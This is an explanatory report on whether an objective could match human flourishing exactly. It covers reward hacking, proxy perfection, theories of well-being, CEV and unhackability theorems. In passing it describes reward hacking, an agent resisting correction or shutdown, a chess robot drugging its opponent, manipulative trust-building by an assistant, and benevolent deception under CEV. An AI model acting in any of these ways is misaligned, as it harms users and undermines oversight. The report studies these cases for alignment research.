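# Perfect Proxy Goals in AI Alignment: Can an Objective Match Human Flourishing Exactly, and Would That Be Enough?

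## What a perfect proxy is, and how an agent could still go wrong on the way

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it concerns objectives, the scores or goals that developers give a system to pursue. Developers can rarely measure what they care about or write it down in full, so they use a stand-in, called a proxy. A perfect proxy ranks outcomes or courses of action exactly as the real goal would. In this report, the real goal is human flourishing, which means people's lives going well in the ways they have reason to care about. Researchers and philosophers dispute whether any objective could match it exactly, and whether a match would be enough, since an AI system with the right aim might still do harm while pursuing it.

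### Proxies and the true value

Proxies are familiar outside AI. Schools track test scores because they care about education, and governments track GDP because they care about welfare. Neth adds step counts for health and citation counts for good research in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of when this practice goes wrong. Each measure stands in for a true value, which is what people actually have reason to care about. In formal models, the true value is a function that assigns a number to each state of the world or each course of action. The function can be arbitrarily complicated, and the models do not assume that anyone can write it down. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) explains that designers use something simpler because they cannot directly measure an aim such as "maximize happiness", and so cannot reward a system for it. They can, however, program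 a reward based on the length of a trip in seconds.

Neth distinguishes several kinds of proxy. One may leave out some of the things that matter. Another may include them all but weigh them wrongly, as when someone who doesn't know the right weights simply adds two goods together. A third may track something nobody values in itself, in the hope that it correlates with something they do. All of these can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy while doing badly by the true value. A powerful agent makes this problem worse. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, an agent that searches hard for high scores will in effect seek out the cases where the proxy exceeds the true value. If the proxy matched the true value exactly, no such cases would exist, and any remaining harm would need another explanation.

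### Policies, trajectories and world models

Most of the formal work uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. The agent acts in a world that moves from one state to the next. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions that a policy produces, not just the final state. A reward function gives each state or step a number, and the agent's task is to maximise the total or the average.

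Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, write the total, or return, of a trajectory through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and two routes both arrive at their second step in a state worth 10, with nothing to gain or lose afterwards. The route through a neutral state returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The route through a state worth −5 returns −5 + 9 = 4. Both end in the same place. A reward function that attaches numbers only to states can therefore still count harm done on the way, provided that somebody gave the harmful state its negative number.

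An agent that plans also needs a world model, a representation of what its actions will lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, keep this separate from the objective. Their agent first learns its environment $\rho$, which gives, for every policy $\pi$, the probability $\rho(o\mid\pi)$ of each outcome $o$. It then picks the policy with the highest value of

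$$\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid\pi)\,\hat r(o),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy. The formula has two places for an error. The agent may choose badly because $\hat r$ scores outcomes wrongly, or because the $\rho$ it relies on predicts the wrong outcomes. Marklund and colleagues assume a correct $\rho$, since their subject is a very capable agent. A perfect proxy would make $\hat r$ correct and leave $\rho$ exactly as good or bad as it was.

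### Ends and means

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot sent for coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to get out of a truck's way, because it can't fetch the coffee if the truck crushes it.

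The two kinds of goal can lead to the same behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may simply like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant would serve her better by finding a healthier ice cream.

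Some writers reject a sharp line between ends and means. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* starts from eudaimonia, the ancient Greek notion of flourishing, and describes a kind of rational activity in which an action is part of a valued practice, much as a note is part of a melody. If flourishing consists partly in how people live from day to day, an objective that scored only the final state would not be a perfect proxy, however accurately it measured that state.

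### Three senses of "perfect"

"Perfect proxy" has no settled definition, and papers use different tests for related ideas. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks a model's outputs differently from the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they rank policies in the same order. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the correlation between proxy and true reward, which is a matter of degree, while *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* requires only that measurable variables approximate an aim well enough. The tests based on order don't require the scores to match, so a proxy that adds 5 to every true score would pass them.

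A proxy can be perfect in at least three senses. It is perfect over end states if it ranks final states as the true value does, regardless of what happened before them. It is perfect at the optimum if the policy it ranks highest is also best by the true value, even if it ranks other policies differently. In the strictest sense, it is perfect over policies if it ranks every pair of policies as the true value does.

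Suppose a town asks an AI system to end a disease outbreak, and the system can choose among three policies. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | What happens on the way | Cases left at the end | True value | Proxy A (minus the cases left) | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | The system offers a vaccine, and anyone may refuse | 10 | 10 | −10 | 8 | 30 |
| Wait | The system does nothing | 500 | 5 | −500 | 1 | 12 |
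| Force | The system vaccinates by force and injures many people | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 11 |

Proxy A is perfect over end states, because a town is better off ending up with fewer cases. But it gives its highest score to Force, the worst policy by the true value. Proxy B is perfect at the optimum, because it ranks Persuade first, as the true value does, but it ranks Force above Wait. Proxy C is perfect over policies, although its scores are very different from the true values.

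Proxies B and C produce the same behaviour as long as the agent can carry out its first choice. If the vaccine supply fails and Persuade is no longer possible, an agent with proxy B turns to Force, while an agent with proxy C waits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a small grid world, a board of squares that contains a goal and a fire. A designer who specifies only the best policy, reaching the goal quickly, has not said whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still for ever.

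In one of Neth's models, the proxy and the true value have the same maximum but rank some other outcomes differently. The true value is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are amounts of two goods that cannot fall below zero or add up to more than 5. Both functions reach their maximum when all the resources go to $y$. But 5 units of $x$ alone have a true value of 5 and a proxy score of 0, while 1 unit of $y$ alone has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1.

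The end-state sense is weaker still when outcomes are uncertain, even for someone who thinks that only the end state matters. An agent that has to act under uncertainty needs a proxy with the right spacing between end states as well as the right order. For example, three end states might be truly worth 0, 1 and 10, while a proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10, which is the right order but the wrong spacing. An even chance of the best and the worst state has a true expected value of 5, so it is better than the certainty of the middle state, which is worth 1. The proxy also gives the gamble an expected score of 5, but it scores the middle state 9, so an agent maximizing the proxy would choose the middle state.

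Skalse and colleagues also study a looser standard than equivalence. They call a proxy unhackable if no switch of policy that raises the expected proxy score ever lowers the expected true one. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen passes. It never reverses a true ranking, yet it is not perfect even at the optimum, because a robot that skips the kitchen scores 2, the same as a robot that cleans everything. (Once the agent may also choose its actions at random, they prove, hardly anything short of equivalence passes.)

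All of these standards are relative to a set of policies, and that set is larger for a more capable agent. In a discussion of alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, one commenter imagines a robot whose objective is to beat him at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug his tea. Both robots have the same objective, which ranks drugging the tea highly, but the weak one can't do it. A claim that a proxy is perfect over policies therefore has to cover the policies the agent will be able to carry out later, as well as those its designers have seen.

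### Scoring results and scoring conduct

Objectives also differ in whether they evaluate outcomes or the agent's actions directly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues call outcome-based objectives "consequentialist" and action-based ones "deontological." A designer who does not know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, which is an outcome-based objective. Training an agent to imitate human doctors uses an action-based one. Marklund and colleagues think that much of the promise of very capable AI depends on outcome-based objectives, because people cannot demonstrate what they do not know how to do. They also worry about these objectives, because they leave the agent free to use methods that nobody considered.

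An outcome-based objective can take into account what happens on the way to a goal, because the definition of an outcome isn't limited to the final state. In one example from the same work, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and the outcome is the entire trajectory of future observations: requests, incoming data, and logs from tests and use. Damage at any point can lower the score, but only if it shows up in those observations.

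Abel and colleagues likewise let a task be an ordering over trajectories, so a designer can ask an agent to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. Neth goes further and notes that anyone who cares about fairness and justice can build those concerns into the utility function. An outcome-based objective can therefore, in principle, be sensitive to almost anything about how an agent behaves, though the people who set it may not have included those things.

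### The argument, and why a perfect agent seems immune to it

With these terms in hand, the worry about harm on the way comes down to three premises.

1. The agent's final aim is right: it pursues human flourishing, or a perfect proxy for it.
2. Reaching that aim requires intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, influencing people and changing things that others depend on.
3. The rightness of the aim does not by itself make those steps acceptable.

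An agent with the right aim may therefore still do harm, or act in ways people would reject, before it achieves that aim. We can call this intermediate misalignment. The third premise draws on ordinary moral experience. For example, building a hospital is good, but a founder who steals the money for it has still done wrong. However, the premise is convincing only if "aim" means an end state. If the aim is a ranking of whole policies, the founder's policy already includes the theft, so the ranking covers it.

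The strongest objection begins there. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its score on a proxy that is perfect over policies. An agent that predicts correctly and optimises fully chooses a policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score of any available to it. Since $J$ and $\hat J$ rank policies in the same order, $\hat\pi$ also has the highest true value. If $\hat\pi$ includes a harmful step, then no available policy without that step would have been better overall.

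The objection doesn't need a proxy this strict. If an agent reaches its best policy, the proxy only has to be perfect at the optimum. The stricter sense matters when optimisation falls short, as it does in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation keep trained models from perfectly satisfying their objectives, however well those objectives are specified. An agent that ends up with its second-best or hundredth-best policy needs a proxy that is accurate for those policies too.

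Hubinger reaches a similar conclusion from definitions. He calls an agent "intent aligned" if the best policy for the objective it appears to pursue would contain no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous, and "capability robust" if it pursues that objective well even in unfamiliar conditions. Together, he argues, the two properties ensure that the agent acts acceptably. A reviewer of the post raises the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous system. It is hard to say in what sense this researcher lacks competence. The case does not refute Hubinger's claim, because a researcher who foresaw everything would not build the system. But it does show that "pursues that objective well" has to mean more than ordinary competence, which leaves room for a disastrous mistake about consequences.

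The objection holds if its conditions are met. Anyone who still expects intermediate misalignment has to argue either that a real agent would not meet those conditions, or that even if it did, the best policy by the true value would not always be one that people would accept. There are five ways to make this case.

1. The proxy ignores the route, because it is perfect over end states and counts nothing that happens before them.
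2. The true value itself accepts the harm, so that a perfect proxy ranks a harmful policy first and is correct to do so.
3. The agent resists people who cannot verify its goal and who therefore try to correct it or switch it off, since an agent that stays in operation can do more for almost any goal.
4. The agent's predictions are wrong, and a policy that it chose for good results produces bad ones.
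5. Training gave the agent a different goal from the one its developers specified, however exact their specification was.

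## The case that human flourishing cannot be stated as one exact objective

All five arguments assume that some objective could match human flourishing in at least one of the three senses. Many philosophers and some AI researchers doubt this. The more radical objection is that no exact objective exists, because flourishing may not rank all outcomes against each other, in which case no function could match it exactly. The more modest objection is that a complete ranking exists but people cannot write it down, because they don't know it, it is too complicated, or it covers situations they cannot describe. An AI system might still learn such a ranking. Without one, no designer can produce a proxy that is perfect over policies, and something other than flourishing has to settle the cases that flourishing leaves open.

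### Four accounts of a good life

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure and freedom from pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, or what one would want if well informed. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Aristotelians think flourishing is exercising human capacities well over a whole life.

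A variation on Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), shows how these accounts differ. Anna is a doctor who believes she has cured a disease and her friends love her. Both beliefs are false, but actors keep up the pretence all her life, and she is delighted with how things have gone. Her colleague Ben really has cured a disease and really has friends, but he worries a lot and enjoys himself much less.

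A hedonist has to say that Anna has the better life. A desire theorist will choose Ben's, because Anna wanted to cure the disease, not just to believe she had. Ben's life also ranks higher on most objective lists, and an Aristotelian would prefer it too, since he is practising medicine and friendship while she only seems to be. But if Anna had known about the illusion, asked for it and wanted nothing else, the desire theorist would choose her life, while the objective list theorist would still choose Ben's. Objective list theorists and Aristotelians would disagree about a third person, who has true beliefs, good health and loyal friends but receives everything from servants and never exerts himself. He would score perfectly on a list of just those goods, but Aristotle thought that even someone with every virtue would not be flourishing if he slept through his life.

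An AI system whose proxy exactly matched pleasure would have good reason to build Anna's illusion for everybody. By the other accounts, that proxy would not be perfect even at the optimum. This mismatch is hard to spot in advance because the accounts agree about most ordinary cases. Hunger, illness and loneliness are bad according to all of them, so a designer who checked a proxy only against everyday life could not tell which account it matched.

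Still, this disagreement supports only the modest doubt. If hedonism is true, an exact objective exists and the other theorists are wrong about what it is.

### What one benchmark counts

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, avoids choosing between the accounts. He lists five domains that he argues nearly everyone wants for their own sake: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. A longer version adds financial stability, which helps people keep the other five.

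*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turned this list into a test for language models and added faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension. More than three quarters of its 1,229 questions have a fixed correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and moral judgment. The rest ask for advice in free text, and other language models grade the answers as experts in each dimension. A grader can also score answers to questions from other dimensions, so if a model suggests talking to one's family about retirement savings, the relationships grader may give it credit.

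Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, though it scored only 43 for faith. No model reached 90, the threshold for strong alignment, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary.

They also list what the benchmark leaves out, including job losses, environmental costs, differences between cultures, and risks that appear only when models operate at scale. A more basic limit is that the benchmark scores only what a model writes, so it cannot show whether people who follow the model's advice end up flourishing.

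The method of combining the seven scores also matters. Hilliard and colleagues use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the seventh root, so that a low score in one dimension drags down the total. GPT-3.5 Turbo then beats Mistral Small 3 by 56 to 55, but a plain average of the same published scores puts Mistral ahead by about 58 to 57. The two methods differ in how much strength in one part of life can make up for weakness in another, and no test question can settle how much it should.

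### Goods without a common scale

Isaiah Berlin, the political philosopher, held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies this to AI. A utility function gives every state a number and so places all states in a single order. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for liberty and safety.

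Berlin's view is influential, which is not the same as proven. Ruth Chang gives a more precise argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Take a person choosing between a life as a teacher, $T$, and a life as a musician, $M$. She has thought hard about both, and neither seems better. Are they exactly equal? If so, any small improvement should tip the balance. But add a slightly higher salary to the teaching job, giving $T^{+}$, and she may find that $T^{+}$ is still no better than $M$, although it is clearly better than $T$. A function that scored two lives equally whenever neither was better would need

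$$u(T)=u(M),\qquad u(T^{+})=u(M),\qquad u(T^{+})>u(T),$$

which is impossible. Chang concludes that the two lives are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers conclude that the lives are incomparable. No single utility function can represent the case on either view.

Critics accept that people hesitate in this way but explain it differently. Donald Regan thinks that one life is better or the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. If he is right, the exact function exists. John Broome suggests that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no fact about exactly where one life becomes better than the other. Many slightly different functions would then fit flourishing equally well, so no single one would be correct.

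A designer could accommodate parity by giving the agent a set of functions and counting one outcome as better only when all of them rank it higher. Spizzirri replies that the agent must still act, so it has to weigh the goods after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system making millions of decisions. He is right that the agent must choose, but an arbitrary choice between two options on a par is not a mistake about flourishing, since neither is better. An agent that maximised any one function in the set would never pick an option that every function ranked below another available one. Parity therefore rules out a proxy that is perfect over policies, but not one that is good enough at the optimum. It also leaves a political problem, because a weighting that is harmless when one person chooses a career may not be harmless when an AI system applies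 it to a whole country.

### Values that change

People's values also change over time, and an AI system can help to change them. Imagine a retired man who loves painting. His AI companion can help him paint, or it can gradually turn him towards an easy game that it can supply without end. Suppose painting is worth 8 by his present values and would not change them, while the game is worth 3 by his present values and 10 by the values he would come to have. An objective based on his present values ranks painting higher, while one based on his later values ranks the game higher. The second kind of objective also gives an agent a reason to make people easy to please. But always judging by present values would imply that nobody can benefit from an education that changes what they care about.

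Spizzirri thinks the problem is deeper, because a system's operation can change what the words in its objective mean. In his example, developers train an assistant to obtain consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant becomes part of people's lives and cultivates their trust, since trusting users are easier to assist. They now approve things they would once have refused, so they can give explicit approval without making an unmanipulated choice. Spizzirri argues that the original objective could not have distinguished between these two meanings of consent because the distinction did not yet exist.

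This example is weaker than it looks because courts distinguished consent from undue influence long before chatbots existed, so more careful developers could have drawn the line in advance. The argument is stronger against the claim that developers could draw every such line in advance.

One could also reply to the problem of change itself by defining the true value as a function of the whole trajectory, rather than of what somebody wants at a particular moment. This function would give credit for growth through experience and take it away for manipulation. But it would have to separate good changes from bad ones in every case, and theories of flourishing also differ on which changes are good. A hedonist would not object to the game if it gave the man more pleasure over his lifetime.

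### People who disagree

An objective for humanity also has to combine many people's rankings, and the group may have no clear ranking even if each person does. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No function can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Every rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking breaks at least one of a few modest-looking conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result.

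The usual response to Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings, which do not show how much anyone gains or loses. If flourishing comes in amounts that can be compared between people, an objective can add them up. A sum ranks a world where two people's flourishing stands at 9 and 1 above a world where both have 4, but someone who gives priority to the worse-off person prefers the second world. That person and someone who favors the sum may agree completely about how well each life goes and still want different objectives.

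Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also object to a single objective. They want AI systems to support flourishing, but they point out that its ingredients vary with culture, stage of life and circumstance. A system that maximises well-being as one quantity may therefore push people towards somebody else's idea of a good life while claiming to help them. They would leave users and communities to decide what a system should aim at. A defender of exact objectives could reply that self-direction is part of flourishing, so an exact objective would already count it. That is a fair reply to the charge of omission, but somebody still has to decide how much self-direction counts against health or safety, and Laukkonen and colleagues want people to keep that decision.

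*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) links moral disagreement to safety. It conjectures that an agent unsure of the right thing to do is more likely to tolerate other people's choices than one certain that it knows best. If so, giving an agent one exact objective and no doubt about it might be unwise even if it were possible.

### Options nobody has imagined

People can at least describe the options discussed so far. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, asks what happens when an AI system has options that its designers couldn't have conceived of. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans who serve the ants.

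In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they cannot help when an infection strikes, and the colonies die. In the second, humans have more freedom and feel satisfaction for each anteater they kill. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters beside the colonies to spear them at once. Some ants get eaten. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they could not have ruled it out, because they have no concept of a farm.

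The next three memoirs describe tighter restrictions. In the first, humans may study disease but take only the kinds of action they took before. In the second, they may only give the ants information, and in the third, they may use only methods that ants would recognise. Humans fail to stop the fungus in all three, since no ant could think to ask for an antifungal. In the sixth memoir, humans must protect what ants hold dear but may do anything else. They fill the galaxy with laboratories for the ants' safety, while the ants stay on Earth in unaltered ant hills because the Ant Hill is sacred. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to travel, even if it meant living in a slightly different hill.

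The seventh memoir comes closest to an exact objective. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree, and Conitzer doubts that there is a correct answer. An ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant, so what it wanted may have no bearing on what real ants want.

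The first six arguments concern what people can specify, and a reasonable answer to them is that an objective does not have to list the options it ranks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on alignment, gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred, a hunter-gatherer, may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. His existing concerns, for his family or for his own life, already apply to an outcome he has never imagined. The seventh argument is harder to answer this way because it concerns choices to which existing concerns may not apply at all.

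Conitzer himself considers several replies. Superintelligent AI may not be as far above people as people are above ants, in which case people could still give useful input with enough effort and help. Or moral realism may be true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong which a superintelligent system could discover. But he notes that the right thing might turn out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. Since the answer seems to depend on so many unsolved questions, he suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the other problems of philosophy.

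### Fragile value

If people can't write the objective exactly, even a near miss could lose almost everything of value, according to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has the right feelings but doesn't care what they are about. It feels that it has made a discovery, found love and helped a friend, without doing any of these things. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky writes, though he adds that not every blow would do it. In a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most.

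The force of these examples depends on how goods combine. If the goods in a life add up, a future without novelty loses only novelty's share. If they multiply, as in the benchmark's geometric mean, a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. The repeated experience in Yudkowsky's example seems worthless because pleasure without novelty seems worth very little, which is a judgment about how these particular goods interact. He offers no general proof and refers readers to his other essays for most of the argument. Other writers dispute that near misses must lose so much value. Fragility is also no evidence that an exact objective doesn't exist, because a proxy can miss the true value only if that value is definite enough to miss.

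### Pointing at the objective without writing it

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky rejects short lists of moral principles for a similar reason. He argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that a machine given ten principles would disregard everything else. He proposes instead to define the objective by a procedure. The AI system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. He calls the result coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

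In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He decides to take A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take B. In harder cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the procedure would extrapolate Fred's wish to be a better person and leave out the murder.

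Yudkowsky describes three signs that such extrapolation may be going wrong. A person's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict one another ("muddle"), or be hard for the present person to understand ("distance"). The system acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it considers how strong the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A firm preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing something about. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic, the system should stop and fail visibly instead of guessing. CEV is meant as a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

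The main objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that it relies on too much agreement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises CEV for implying that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. Some disagreement may have other sources. Two people who knew everything and had thought for a thousand years might still disagree about how to weigh liberty against equality.

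*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) replies that CEV need not require or produce complete agreement. It compares the process to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Yudkowsky's rules support this reply, since they require the system to leave options open where people's wishes diverge. But CEV then gives no ranking where extrapolated wishes diverge, so it is a perfect proxy over policies only if people would eventually agree about nearly everything.

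CEV also has to be defined before it can run. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different final ones, and that some of the problems he was working on might be "impossible or ill-defined". *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) adds that an agent following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. The paper proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish may override. A supporter of CEV might answer that deception is not wrong if everyone would endorse it on full reflection. Either way, CEV offers a way to avoid writing the objective down, provided that people would agree after reflection. If they would still disagree, a better procedure for extrapolating their wishes would only make the disagreement clearer.

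## What mathematics says about inexact objectives

If flourishing has an exact ranking but nobody can write it down, developers will give an AI system an objective that is only close to the right one, and how close it has to be matters a great deal. Skalse and colleagues study when a proxy can never mislead an agent that tries to raise its score. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), study what happens to the things a proxy leaves out. Marklund and colleagues study how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their theorems are discouraging, though some of their assumptions are much more realistic than others.

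### When a proxy can never mislead

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of true reward under a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

One such reversal is enough to fail the test, but ties don't count as reversals. A proxy that rewarded a robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen could therefore pass when each room was truly worth 1.

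Other simplifications are unhackable only for certain true values. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a designer who doesn't know this assigns 1 to each. The proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

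In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen fails too. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. A gamble that cleans the whole house with probability 5/12 and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy score of 2 × 5/12, about 0.83, and an expected true value of 3 × 5/12, or 1.25. The proxy therefore ranks the gamble below cleaning only the attic, even though the gamble has the higher expected true value.

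Skalse and colleagues use this kind of gamble in a general proof. They start with an unhackable pair of reward functions, neither of which is trivial (a trivial function gives every policy the same value). Some policy must then be best by both functions and another worst by both, since otherwise there would already be a reversal. An agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start can mix these two policies, playing the best one with any probability.

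For any other policy $\pi$, some mixture with probability $\alpha$ on the best policy has the same true value as $\pi$, and some mixture with probability $\beta$ on the best policy has the same proxy score. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ on one measure and lower on the other. An unhackable pair therefore has $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, so both functions rank all policies in the same order. For the robot that cleans only the attic, $\alpha$ is 1/3 and $\beta$ is 1/2, so the halfway mixture has probability 5/12 on the best policy.

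This proof needs an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. Many agents in reinforcement learning use stationary policies instead, which choose actions from the current state alone. In a hallway, a mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" picks one direction and keeps to it, while a stationary agent that mixes the two moves decides afresh at every step. For stationary policies, the proof uses visit counts. The visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum,

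$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Each reward function $R$ is therefore like an even slope over the space of visit counts. If two slopes point in different directions, then from any point with room to move all around it, some small step goes up one slope and down the other, which is a reversal. Two functions avoid reversals only if their slopes point in the same direction, and then they rank all policies alike.

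The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which every small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region. On such a set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable are equivalent. The result still holds when only good policies are considered, because the set of policies whose value is within some margin of the best contains an open set. So does the set of policies that are nearly deterministic but explore a little. If a proxy makes distinctions among near-optimal policies and never reverses a true ranking there, its slope must therefore be right, and it must rank bad policies correctly too.

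Skalse and colleagues conclude that if people reward a robot only for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, some change of policy would improve its score on that task and make things worse overall. This is because the reward is not equivalent to a function that represents all of their values.

### Finite sets of policies, and a correction

The argument from slopes fails for a finite set of policies, because it relies on being able to vary a policy slightly in every direction. This case matters because an agent with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, and for any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. One can find it by gradually changing the true reward until it is about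 to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the two policies tie, so the changed reward no longer distinguishes between them but has not yet reversed the order of any pair.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about errors in an agent's predictions, points out that the claim also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single straight line. Expected reward changes at a constant rate along a line, so it can only rise, fall or stay flat. Two non-trivial reward functions therefore rank the policies in either the same order, which makes them equivalent, or the opposite order, which makes them hackable. Any two points lie on a line, so a set of two policies, the smallest that the original theorem allowed, is a counterexample when the true reward ranks one above the other. The correction is minor, because a designer can easily recognise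 and exclude such sets.

Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that some simplification exists, which may not be one the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two states and two actions, where an agent has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orders of these policies. In one of those 12, a designer can tie the two lowest policies and keep the rest of the order. But the designer can't do the same with the middle two, because any reward function that ties them either ties all four policies or puts the highest and lowest on the same side of the tied pair.

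Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability may be too strict. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, even when an agent would probably never find them. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible change of policy, but it doesn't establish how often an agent would find a harmful change.

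### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

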